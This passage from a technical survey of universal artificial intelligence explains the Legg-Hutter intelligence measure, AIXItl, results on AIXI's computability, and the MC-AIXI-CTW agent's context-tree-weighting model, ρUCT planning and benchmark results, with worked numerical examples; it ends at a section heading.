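The sum is over all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. The rewards define the goals, the sum accounts for the range of environments, and the weights express a preference for simplicity.

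Simple environments dominate the total. An environment of 10 bits contributes at most 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, while one of 30 bits contributes at most about a billionth. A policy with perfect scores in a million different 30-bit environments and no reward anywhere else would have an intelligence of about 0.00093, slightly less than that of a policy with a perfect score in a single 10-bit environment.

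If Υ uses the same class of environments, weights and way of counting rewards as AIXI, then Υ(π) is the value of π in the mixture. AIXI maximises this value, so no policy can score higher. This result follows from the definitions, so it isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

Legg and Hutter defended the weights in Υ with Occam's razor, arguing that people generally consider it rational to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this defence. The defence is incomplete, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same data, while the weights determine how much success in each environment counts. A person can believe that simple explanations are more often true and still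 think that skill in a complex environment deserves more credit. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares. This is a reason for the weights to shrink, but not for choosing 2^(−K(μ)) in particular.

According to *Universal Intelligence*, a definition of intelligence should ideally also work as a practical test. The paper's own definition can't be used directly as a test, because nobody can compute K or run an agent in infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximate version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

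### AIXItl, a computable version

AIXI needs little experience, but the theory includes no penalty for computation. Hutter illustrated this with the RSA cipher, whose security rests on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. A short program can decrypt a message by trying every possible factor, so AIXI can learn to decrypt from very little data, even though the program might run for longer than the age of the universe.

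Hutter considered and rejected the obvious remedy of limiting the mixture to environment programs of at most l bits that respond within t steps. The agent would still have to search the whole tree of possible futures, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the horizon. It would also be better only than other agents that search by brute force, which play chess very poorly when given only a reasonable amount of time.

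AIXItl searches over agent programs instead of environment programs. In every cycle, each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of how much future reward it would earn in the mixture ξ if it stayed in control. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Because a poor program could be chosen by overestimating its reward, AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof that their estimates never exceed their actual value in ξ, in any cycle and after any history.

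The algorithm has a set-up phase and then repeats one cycle:

1. Write down every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a fixed limit on the length of proofs, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs for which such a proof turns up.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for at most t steps. If one has not answered by then, set its claim to zero and its action to an arbitrary one.
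4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

A made-up case with four programs shows how the selection works.

| Program | Actual value in ξ | Claim | Proof of at most l_P bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | yes | AIXItl takes its action |
| B | 50 | 5 | yes | loses to A's higher claim |
| C | 8 | 100 | none exists, since C exaggerates | discarded |
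| D | 60 | 55 | none, since the shortest proof is too long | discarded |

It may seem odd that a program can have a provable claim about a value that no computer can calculate. The claim only has to stay below that value. A program can approximate the value from below by simulating more and more environments, stop after a fixed number of steps, and claim the amount it has reached by then. Such a claim is always provable, and with enough time it comes as close to the true value as one likes. The argument requires rewards that are never negative, because otherwise a further environment could lower the total. (The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, also acts on proofs, but uses them to rewrite its own code.)

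The computing time per cycle is of order t · 2^l. For l = 100, which allows programs of about 12 bytes, 2^l is about 10³⁰. The set-up phase takes far longer, of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, it would take around 10³⁰⁷ steps. AIXItl is computable, but nobody could run it with limits large enough to be useful.

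In his abstract, Hutter describes AIXItl as more intelligent than any other agent with limits t and l. The theorem behind this shows only that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program that is no longer than l bits, answers within t steps and has a proof of at most l_P bits. It therefore compares the programs' provable claims rather than the rewards they earn. In the table, B and D would both earn more than A. Hutter thought that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a policy was unlikely to find good actions without some process of justifying them, but he conceded that the justification might not translate into a provable estimate of reward.

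Another weakness he pointed out is that control can pass to a different program in every cycle. A program may have to continue a plan that another one started, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game halfway through. Changing programs does much less harm between loosely connected episodes, such as separate games.

AIXItl also uses far more time than the programs it is compared with, about 2^l · t steps per cycle instead of t. A program given the same total time might do better. Hutter would have preferred an agent that was the best possible within its own time limit, but suspected that none exists.

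### How uncomputable AIXI is

Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI itself was at least approximable, meaning that some algorithm would produce a sequence of actions that eventually settled on the right one, although nobody could tell when it had done so. His 2012 review likewise called AIXI ["limit-computable"]. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter found that AIXI is not limit-computable in general.

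A function f is limit computable if some program, given an input x and a number k, outputs a guess that converges to f(x) as k grows. One can stop at any time and take the current guess. For example, a program can guess whether another program halts by running it for k steps and answering "halts" if it has halted by then and "does not halt" otherwise. As k grows, the answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it remains "does not halt", nobody can be sure that it is final. Kolmogorov complexity is also limit computable. For functions beyond this level, unlimited running time is not enough, and a computer would need a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any given program halts.

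AIXI is not computable in the ordinary sense, whichever reference machine is used, and this can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. Another program could then use it to build an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts exactly as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. AIXI would learn that its own policy earns nothing here, so the value it expects from that policy would fall towards zero. But this environment has some positive weight w in the mixture, so the mixture gives deviating a value of at least w. Once the expected value of AIXI's own policy falls below w, deviating is better, which contradicts the definition of that policy as optimal.

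There are two further obstacles to limit computability, and one is ties between actions. A program can estimate the value of each action more and more closely, but if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, and the program may never settle on one. Either action would do, but it is hard to establish that they are tied.

An ε-optimal policy avoids this problem. Its value after every history is within some fixed ε > 0 of the best attainable. A program can then keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than a small margin. Because the estimates converge, the program eventually stops switching. The margins can shrink from cycle to cycle so that the total loss stays below ε. Leike and Hutter add that ε can also shrink towards zero as the agent ages, so little is lost by giving up exact optimality.

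The other obstacle is Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. The mixture ξ is a semimeasure, so it gives some probability to environments that stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. The second action has the higher value under the original definition, because the reward of 1 lies in a future that ends. To apply this definition, a program would have to determine whether an environment continues forever, which no finite simulation can establish. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a recursive definition that counts every reward received before the end. Each further cycle can then only add to the total, and a program can approximate the value in the limit.

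Their results for the different versions of AIXI are as follows, where each level above limit computability requires a more powerful oracle.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | at most two levels above; not limit computable for some reference machines | at most one level above; not limit computable for some reference machines |
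| Infinite horizon, recursive definition | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |

The abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. The paper proves this for AIXI itself only under the original infinite-horizon definition and for specially constructed reference machines. It leaves open whether an exactly optimal AIXI is limit computable with a fixed lifetime or under the recursive definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats that AIXI is not limit computable "by default", and argues that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be limit computable.

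With ever more computing time, a program can approximate ε-optimal versions of AIXI that have a fixed lifetime or use the recursive definition, in the sense that it eventually settles on a good action for each history. This can fail for the original infinite-horizon agent, because with some reference machines no program settles on the right actions for every history, even with unlimited time. Leike and Hutter proved that, for some reference machines, even an ε-optimal AIXI with a fixed lifetime is not computable, so no program can work out in advance how long to wait before trusting the approximation's current answer. Before it settles, more computing may change a good action into a bad one.

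## MC-AIXI-CTW, 2009 to 2011: how the agent learns a model

AIXItl was far too slow to run, and MC-AIXI-CTW was the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. Its designers circulated a first description in 2009, and *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) set out the full version. MC-AIXI-CTW keeps AIXI's formula but replaces the two parts that make it intractable. The agent samples possible futures with a search method named ρUCT instead of carrying out expectimax in full. It also replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. This class is far smaller, but a computer can evaluate the sum over it exactly and quickly.

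Context Tree Weighting (CTW), the algorithm that evaluates the sum, comes from data compression. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) relied on a close link between compression and prediction. If a predictor gives a sequence the probability p, arithmetic coding can store that sequence in fewer than log₂(1/p) + 2 bits. Earlier methods used the data to select one model and then predicted with it. They needed tuning parameters that made no difference in the long run but could matter a great deal for sequences of realistic length. CTW instead averages over all the models, as Solomonoff's mixture does.

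### Estimating one probability

The smallest component of CTW estimates the probability of a 1 from past counts. After a zeros and b ones, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator predicts a 1 with probability

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

The estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is ½ before any data and ¼ after a single 0. After three zeros and seven ones, it is 7.5/11, or about 0.68. Adding ½ to each count keeps the estimate strictly between 0 and 1, so neither bit value ever has zero probability.

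The estimator is itself a Bayesian mixture over all coins, where each coin has a fixed probability θ of producing a 1 and the prior density is proportional to θ^(−½) · (1 − θ)^(−½). Multiplying its successive predictions gives the string 01 a probability of ½ × ¼ = 1/8. The string 10 has the same probability because only the counts of 0s and 1s matter, so a program needs to store only those two counts for each estimator.

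The KT estimator loses little by having to learn θ from data. For any string of n bits, the KT probability is at least 1/(2√n) times the probability under the best θ chosen in hindsight. The loss in bits is therefore at most ½ log₂ n + 1, which is about 6 bits for a string of 1,000 and 11 bits for a string of a million. Laplace's older rule, (b + 1)/(a + b + 2), lacks this guarantee. It gives 1,000 zeros in a row a probability of 1/1,001, so it loses about 10 bits.

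### Suffix trees as hypotheses

A single KT estimator treats every bit as another toss of the same coin. A prediction suffix tree uses different coins in different contexts, where a context is a string of the most recent bits. An example from Willems and colleagues has three leaves:

| History ends in | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 00 | 0.5 |

A prediction starts at the root and follows the branch for the last bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on to a leaf. The history 1110 leads to the leaf 10, so the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3. If the past ends in 010, the tree gives the continuation 0110100 a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.006.

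The number of recent bits needed to predict the next one can vary. This tree uses the second-to-last bit only when the last one is 0. A Markov model that always used two bits would need four contexts, and would have to learn separately about 01 and 11 even though the next bit has the same probabilities after both.

The agent does not know the probabilities at the leaves, so each leaf has a KT estimator, and each new bit updates only the estimator at the leaf that predicted it. A hypothesis then specifies only the shape of a tree, M. The probability of the data under M is the product, over all leaves, of the KT probability of the bits predicted at each leaf.

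### Averaging over every tree

The prior weight of a tree M depends on the length of a code for its shape. The code lists the tree's nodes starting from the root, taking the branch for 1 first, with a 1 for every node that branches and a 0 for every leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth D need no symbol, since they cannot branch. If the code has length Γ(M), the tree's prior weight is 2^(−Γ(M)). For example, the three-leaf tree above has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32 when D = 3, and the code 101 and a weight of 1/8 when D = 2. The code is prefix-free, and the weights of all trees up to depth D sum to one.

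Γ plays the role that Kolmogorov complexity (K) plays in AIXI's prior, but unlike K, it is easy to compute, because it only requires counting nodes.

Adding up the trees one by one is infeasible, because it takes time of order 2^(2^D) for trees of depth at most D. A tree of depth at most D + 1 is either a single leaf or a root with two subtrees of depth at most D, so each extra level squares the number of trees and adds one. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 5 of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3, 677 of depth at most 4, and about 10⁴⁵ of depth at most 8.

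CTW stores all of them in one structure, the context tree, which has a node for every context of up to D bits. Each node s, including those with branches below them, counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. These counts give the node's own KT probability, P_KT(s). The node also has a weighted probability, P_w(s). At depth D this equals P_KT(s), and at every other node

P_w(s) = ½ · P_KT(s) + ½ · P_w(0s) · P_w(1s)

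where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that extend s one bit further into the past.

At the root, P_w is exactly the sum over all trees, each with its prior weight:

P_w(root) = Σ_{M} 2^(−Γ(M)) · P(data | M)

The proof works upwards from the deepest nodes. At depth D the only possible subtree is a single leaf, whose code has length zero, so the weighted sum is P_KT(s), as the rule requires. For a higher node, assume the result holds for its two children. A subtree that stops at this node has the single-bit code 0 and contributes ½ · P_KT(s). A subtree that branches has a code of 1 followed by the codes of its two parts, M₁ and M₀, so its weight is ½ · 2^(−Γ(M₁)) · 2^(−Γ(M₀)). The probability of the data is also a product of one factor for each part. Since any M₁ can go with any M₀, the sum over all pairs is the product of two separate sums, just as (a + b)(c + d) gives all four products. By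 assumption those two sums are P_w(1s) and P_w(0s), so the total is the right-hand side of the recursion.

A new bit changes only the nodes whose contexts match the current history, which lie on a single path from the root to depth D. CTW therefore updates D + 1 nodes per bit, or nine nodes for the 10⁴⁵ trees of depth 8, and the result is exact apart from rounding. A full context tree of depth 96 would have about 10²⁹ nodes, but the program creates a node only when its context first occurs, so memory grows by at most D + 1 nodes per bit.

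### Four bits by hand

Veness and colleagues illustrate the context tree with D = 2 and the bits 1001. The first two bits, 10, serve only as the initial context. The third bit, 0, follows the context 10, and the fourth bit, 1, follows the context 00. The table gives each node's values after the third and fourth bits. A node that has counted no bits has a probability of 1, because a product with no factors is 1.

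| Node | Bits counted after the third bit | P_KT | P_w | Bits counted after the fourth bit | P_KT | P_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| root | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 5/32 |

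After the fourth bit, node 0 has the value ½ × 1/8 + ½ × (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/16. The root's value is then ½ × 1/8 + ½ × (3/16 × 1) = 5/32.

The root's value is the probability of all the bits so far, so the predicted probability of the fourth bit is the root's value after that bit divided by its value before. A 1 had probability (5/32)/(1/2) = 5/16. If the bit had been 0, the root's value would have been 11/32, so a 0 had probability 11/16.

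With D = 2 there are only five trees, so a direct sum can confirm the result.

| Tree | Code | Prior weight | Probability of the two bits | Weight × probability | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No branches | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2/5 |
| Branches on the last bit only | 100 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/10 |
| Branches again after a 0 | 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/5 |
| Branches again after a 1 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/10 |
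| All branches | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/5 |

The fifth column adds up to 5/32, as it should. The prediction of 5/16 is the weighted average of the trees' predictions. Three of the trees, with three quarters of the weight, put the third and fourth bits in the same context. That context already contained one 0, so they gave a 1 the probability ¼. The other two separate 00 from 10 and had no data for 00, so they gave a 1 the probability ½. The average is ¾ × ¼ + ¼ × ½ = 5/16. The fourth bit was a 1, so the combined weight of the two trees that separate the contexts rose from 1/4 to 2/5.

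### Actions and percepts

CTW predicts a sequence of bits, while an agent needs to predict percepts given its actions. Veness and colleagues therefore write every action, observation and reward as a fixed number of bits and join them into one history. CTW uses the action bits as context but never predicts them or adds them to its counts. The agent chooses its own actions, and if CTW counted them as data, a tree could gain weight by predicting the agent's actions without predicting the environment any better.

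A small example shows how the mixture learns what an action does. The environment has one action bit and one percept bit, and the percept always copies the action. With D = 1 there are two trees of equal prior weight, one that ignores the action and one that branches on it. After eight cycles, four with each action, the tree that ignores the action has four zeros and four ones in its single leaf, and it gives the percepts a probability of about 0.001. The branching tree has four zeros in one leaf and four ones in the other, and it gives them a probability of about 0.075. The branching tree therefore has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives a probability of about 0.89 to a percept of 1 after action 1.

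*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a shorter paper by Veness, Ng and colleagues from July 2010, used a single context tree for all percept bits. A single tree can mix up observation and reward bits. Suppose each cycle has one action bit, one observation bit and one reward bit. An observation may follow an action bit of 0, and a reward may follow an observation bit of 0. With a short context, the tree counts both in the same place. Treating each whole percept as a single symbol would avoid this, but the agent could then learn nothing from what different observations have in common. In noughts and crosses, one of its test problems, there are 19,683 possible observations, and the agent could not learn from the squares that two boards share.

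The full version of the agent, Veness and colleagues explain, uses one context tree for each bit of the percept, an arrangement with the name FAC-CTW (factored action-conditional CTW). The first tree predicts the first percept bit, the second tree predicts the second given the first, and so on. The tree for bit i has a maximum depth of D + i − 1, so that it can use the bits of the current percept that come before bit i and still reach equally far into the past. A hypothesis is now a choice of one shape for every tree. Its prior weight is the product of their weights, and the sum over all combinations separates into one ordinary CTW sum per tree:

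ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = P_w(root of tree 1) · P_w(root of tree 2) · … · P_w(root of tree k)

where k is the number of bits in a percept. The number of hypotheses multiplies with each additional tree, while the computing time only adds up. Processing one cycle of experience takes time of order D · k, and this does not increase as the agent ages, so it can run for millions of cycles. The agent then puts this ξ into AIXI's planning formula in place of the universal mixture.

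### How quickly the predictions improve

The guarantee for FAC-CTW applies to stationary n-Markov environments. In an n-Markov environment, the next percept depends only on the current action and the last n cycles, and "stationary" means that this dependence never changes. When n = 1, these are the Markov environments of ordinary reinforcement learning. The guarantee also requires D to be large enough to cover the n cycles.

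The argument behind Solomonoff's 1978 theorem still applies. For any choice of tree shapes M, the mixture contains a term with weight 2^(−Γ(M)), and this leads to

total expected squared error ≤ Γ(M) · ln 2 + D_KL(μ ‖ M)

The first term is Solomonoff's K(μ) · ln 2 with Γ in place of K. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that μ and M give to the percepts. It is needed because the leaf probabilities of μ are fixed while those of M are running estimates, so M never matches μ exactly. The KT estimator's small loss keeps this term small. For percepts of one bit, and a tree with L leaves that has the right shape, the bound after t cycles (with t at least L) becomes

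total expected squared error ≤ ln 2 · [ Γ(M) + L · (½ log₂(t/L) + 1) ]

For longer percepts, one adds up the bracketed terms for the separate trees. The total grows like log t, so the average error per cycle shrinks like (log t)/t. Solomonoff's bound does not grow with t, because a program specifies a computable μ completely, including its probabilities, while FAC-CTW has to keep refining its estimates of those probabilities.

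If an environment has the three-leaf tree above, with D = 3, the total error is at most about 14 after 1,000 cycles and about 25 after a million. The upper bound on the average error per cycle therefore falls from about 0.014 to about 0.000025.

As with AIXI, the bound covers only the actions the agent takes. A second theorem of Veness and colleagues limits the error in the agent's estimate of the value of whatever policy it follows. If H is the planning horizon and r_max the largest reward, the squared errors add up to at most 2H³ · r_max² times a sum of the same two quantities, tree code length and leaf losses. The factor H³ makes this a loose guarantee. With a horizon of 10, rewards of at most 1 and the same three-leaf tree, the bound allows an average squared error of at most 41 out of a possible 100 after 1,000 cycles, and at most 0.07 after a million.

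It is harder to prove that the agent also ends up acting well. Hutter's self-optimising theorem would suggest that it does in ergodic environments of this kind, where no mistake is permanent. Veness and colleagues concede that their argument is not fully rigorous, because the theorem requires a countable class of models and the KT estimator averages over a continuum of values of θ. They point out that replacing the continuum with a finely spaced grid would make the class countable and change the agent's behaviour very little.

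### What suffix trees cannot represent

Every tree in the class has a fixed memory of at most D bits. Two histories that agree in their last D bits lead to the same leaf in every tree, so they get the same next prediction unless the counts at the leaves differ. Those counts depend on older data, but they record only how often each bit followed each context. In one test, a version of the video game Pac-Man, each cycle takes up 26 bits of history, so a D of 96 covers fewer than four cycles, too few to remember a password for a thousand cycles.

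The suffix trees in this class also cannot count. If each run of zeros in a sequence has a random length and is followed by an equally long run of ones, a short program can count the zeros and predict where the ones will end. A suffix tree can predict the end only if its context includes both runs and the bit before them, so with D = 96 it can handle runs of at most 47 bits. Even then, it has to learn each length separately, because runs of 10 and 11 lead to different leaves.

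Increasing D extends the memory but can require an enormous tree, because a tree can branch on an old bit only after branching on the newer ones. If the relevant bit lies behind ten bits of noise, the tree needs a separate branch for each of the 1,024 noise patterns and must relearn the bit's effect in each. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees*, concluded that suffix trees cannot efficiently represent environments with long-term dependencies, and turned to trees whose branches can loop back. The order in which a designer writes percepts as bits therefore matters, much as the choice of reference machine does for AIXI. Putting the informative bits last makes the right tree smaller and gives it more prior weight.

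Some rules also have a short program but no small tree under any order. Suppose the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9 if the last 20 bits contain an odd number of ones, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. A few lines of code describe this rule, but its tree must branch on all 20 bits, which gives 2²⁰ leaves (about a million), no two of which share data. With D = 20, the error bound does not drop below the error of always answering ½ until the sequence is nearly eight million bits long.

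Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. In a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image stored row by row, the pixel directly above the current one is 100 bits back. A suffix tree can use that pixel only after branching on the 99 pixels in between.

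## MC-AIXI-CTW, 2009 to 2011: how the agent plans, and what it achieved

The mixture over suffix trees gives MC-AIXI-CTW a probability for every possible next percept, but the agent must still use these probabilities to choose an action. Full expectimax is infeasible because with |A| actions, |X| percepts and a horizon of m steps, it has to consider (|A| · |X|)^m sequences. The Pac-Man test has four actions and 65,536 possible observations. Even ignoring rewards, a horizon of four steps gives 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by 262,144.

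Veness and colleagues replaced the full calculation with ρUCT, which samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures and averages their rewards. It extends UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), an algorithm that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006 and that worked well in programs for the board game Go. ρUCT uses the whole history in place of the Markov states that UCT plans over, and it can sample percepts from any environment model ρ, including a mixture.

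### One simulation

ρUCT builds a tree of possible futures that starts from the current history. At a decision node the agent has to choose an action, and at a chance node the environment has to return a percept. The two alternate, like the maxima and sums in expectimax. Each node stores T, the number of simulations that have passed through it, and V̂, the average total reward that those simulations collected from that node to the horizon.

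One of the test problems, Tiger, shows how a simulation works. Behind one of two doors is a tiger, and behind the other is a pot of gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the other gives 10. Listening costs 1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent has learned these rules and plans five steps ahead. A single simulation might then go as follows:

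1. **Selection.** At the root, the search picks "listen". The learned model samples a reward of −1 and a sound from the left. The tree already has a node for this percept, and there the search picks "open right".
2. **Expansion.** The model samples a reward of 10. The tree has no node for this percept yet, so the search adds one.
3. **Rollout.** Three steps remain. The search fills them with random actions, for example listen, open left, listen, and the model samples their rewards: −1, −100 and −1, a total of −102.
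4. **Backup.** Every node on the path includes the reward that followed it in its average. The new node records −102, "open right" records 10 − 102 = −92, and "listen" at the root records −1 − 92 = −93.

If a node has an average return of V̂ after T simulations, a new return R changes the average to (T · V̂ + R)/(T + 1), and T increases by one. When time runs out, which can be after any number of simulations, ρUCT selects the action with the highest average at the root. In the next cycle, it can reuse the part of the tree that matches the action taken and the percept received.

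The tree contains only percepts that the model has sampled. In noughts and crosses, the model gives all 19,683 possible observations some probability, so expectimax would have to evaluate each of them after every move. Once the model has learned the game, nearly all its samples are possible replies by the opponent, of which there are at most eight.

Random rollouts make the early estimates poor. A random action in Tiger opens a door two times out of three, at an average reward of −45, so it earns about −30 overall. Three such steps lose about 91 points, far more than a sensible player would lose. As the tree grows, chosen actions replace random ones, and in the limit the rollouts have no effect, but they matter when the number of simulations is limited. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues used a CTW model to learn which actions ρUCT tended to choose, then drew the rollout actions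 from that model. This improved the agent's performance significantly in a maze problem, with similar results on the other problems they tried.

### The UCB rule

At each decision node the search has to divide its simulations between actions that look good and actions that it has rarely tried. ρUCT uses the UCB (upper confidence bound) rule, which researchers developed for choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. It first tries every action once. After that, it picks the action a with the highest score

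V̂(ha) / [ m · (r_max − r_min) ] + C · √( ln T(h) / T(ha) )

where h is the history at the node, m is the number of steps left, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. The first term is the average return on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is large for actions with few simulations. A small constant C produces a deep, narrow tree, and a large one produces a shallow, bushy tree.

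Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, five steps remain and C is 1. Of 100 simulations at a node, 80 took action A, with an average return of 3, and 20 took action B, with an average return of 2. A's score is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B's is 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88. The next simulation therefore takes B, despite its lower average. If B's average stays at 2, its score falls below A's after four more simulations.

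This rule lets the search use an average return in place of the maximum in expectimax. The average at a decision node includes the returns of inferior actions, which pull it below the best action's value. But the rule gives those actions a shrinking share of the simulations, so the average approaches that value.

### Updating the model along an imagined path

Within a simulation, the model has to learn from the percepts it has just sampled, or gathering information will have no value in the search. In the earlier example, the safe action S always pays 0.5, while the risky action R has a 0.2 probability of being an action that always pays 1 and otherwise never pays. If a simulation samples a reward of 1 for R, the model should predict 1 for every later use of R in that simulation. A fixed model would instead give R a 0.2 chance of paying each time. R would then appear to be worth only 0.2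 per step, and the search would never favor testing it.

After the simulation, the agent has to remove these updates, since imagined percepts are not evidence about the real environment. ρUCT goes back through the imagined bits in reverse order and undoes each update, which is faster than copying all the context trees before every simulation or rebuilding them from the history. In Pac-Man, a four-cycle simulation changes about 10,000 nodes, and undoing it takes about as many steps. Rebuilding the trees after 250,000 cycles would take about 650 million node updates per simulation.

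The complete agent repeats four steps:

1. Run ρUCT from the current history with a fixed horizon.
2. Take the recommended action, or occasionally a random one.
3. Receive a real percept.
4. Update the context trees permanently with that percept.

### What the theorems guarantee

If every history counts as a separate state, planning to a fixed horizon is a problem that UCT already covers, and Kocsis and Szepesvári's convergence theorem applies. With a suitable C, for every margin ε > 0,

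Pr( | V̂(h) − V(h) | ≤ ε ) → 1 as T(h) → ∞

where V(h) is the exact expectimax value in the model that the search samples from. The probability of choosing an inferior action also goes to zero.

The agent samples from its learned mixture, so the search converges to values under the mixture, which may differ from those in the true environment. In stationary n-Markov environments, the theorem with the H³ bound guarantees that this difference goes to zero for the policy the agent follows, but it doesn't guarantee this for the other actions ρUCT has to compare with that policy.

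Veness and colleagues proved a self-optimising theorem for the actual rewards. The proof treats the last n cycles of an ergodic n-Markov environment as a state, which turns the environment into a Markov decision process, and then applies Hutter's earlier result for such processes. This theorem and the convergence of ρUCT support the claim that MC-AIXI-CTW is self-optimising, although the argument is not completely rigorous because of the KT estimators.

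The planning also differs. The policy in the theorem always plans to the end of the agent's life with an exact calculation, while the agent in the experiments planned between 2 and 12 steps ahead and relied on a finite number of simulations.

### Why the agent needs random exploration

AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward over the rest of its life. MC-AIXI-CTW reasons the same way but counts only the reward within its short horizon. If R has a 10% chance of being the better action, trying it raises expected reward only when more than nine steps remain. An agent with a horizon of four would choose S. In the next cycle it would again look four steps ahead, with no new information about R, and choose S again, so it could run for a million cycles without ever testing R.

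Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random with probability ε · γᵗ in cycle t, and chose ε and γ separately for each problem. In Pac-Man, with ε = 0.9999 and γ = 0.99999, almost all the early actions are random. The probability falls to 37% after 100,000 cycles and 8% after 250,000, by which point the agent has taken about 92,000 random actions. In noughts and crosses, γ is even closer to 1, and about 79% of the first 500,000 actions are random.

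These actions can lose the agent a lot of reward. In Tiger, the schedule leads to about 9,100 random actions in the first 25,000 cycles. At about −30 each, they lose roughly 275,000 in total, which a perfect player, earning about 1.08 per cycle, would need about 250,000 cycles to win back. AIXI's definition counts every reward in the agent's life, including losses while it learns. The main experiments instead measured how well the agent played after it had learned.

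### The test problems

The full 2011 study used nine problems. The agent started each one without knowing the rules, but Veness and colleagues chose its context depth, horizon and exploration schedule for each problem. At various points they switched off exploration, ran the agent for 5,000 cycles and recorded its average reward. The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on a workstation with two quad-core processors. For Pac-Man, where nobody knows the optimum, it shows the range they tested.

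| Problem | Actions | Observations | Horizon | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 4 | 16 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 3 | 3 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 3 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | 9 | 19,683 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
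| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Pac-Man | 4 | 65,536 | 4 | up to 250,000 | 500 to 5,000 | – |

In the 1d-maze and the 4 × 4 grid, every observation is the same, so the agent must work out its position from its past moves. In the cheese maze, a mouse perceives only the walls around its current cell, and several cells look alike. Extended Tiger adds a chair, and the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. Finding the gold gives a reward of 30.

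Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum published in 1996, also sorts histories with a suffix tree, but it splits a leaf when a statistical test indicates that the histories there lead to different future rewards. Active-LZ, by Vivek Farias and colleagues, bases its predictions on the Lempel-Ziv compression method and provably approaches optimal play in n-Markov environments. Given the same amount of experience, MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as both on all eight smaller problems.

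Active-LZ learned much more slowly. It also has to go through every possible percept in each cycle, which made noughts and crosses infeasible. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its statistical tests took so long that Veness and colleagues limited it to 50,000 cycles, or about two days, per problem. No public version of U-Tree existed, so they wrote their own and tuned it for each problem. Comparing the agents by cycles of experience rather than computing time favours MC-AIXI-CTW, because both rivals choose actions from stored value estimates, which takes less computation per decision than a tree search, at least on small problems.

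### Scores, with and without a search tree

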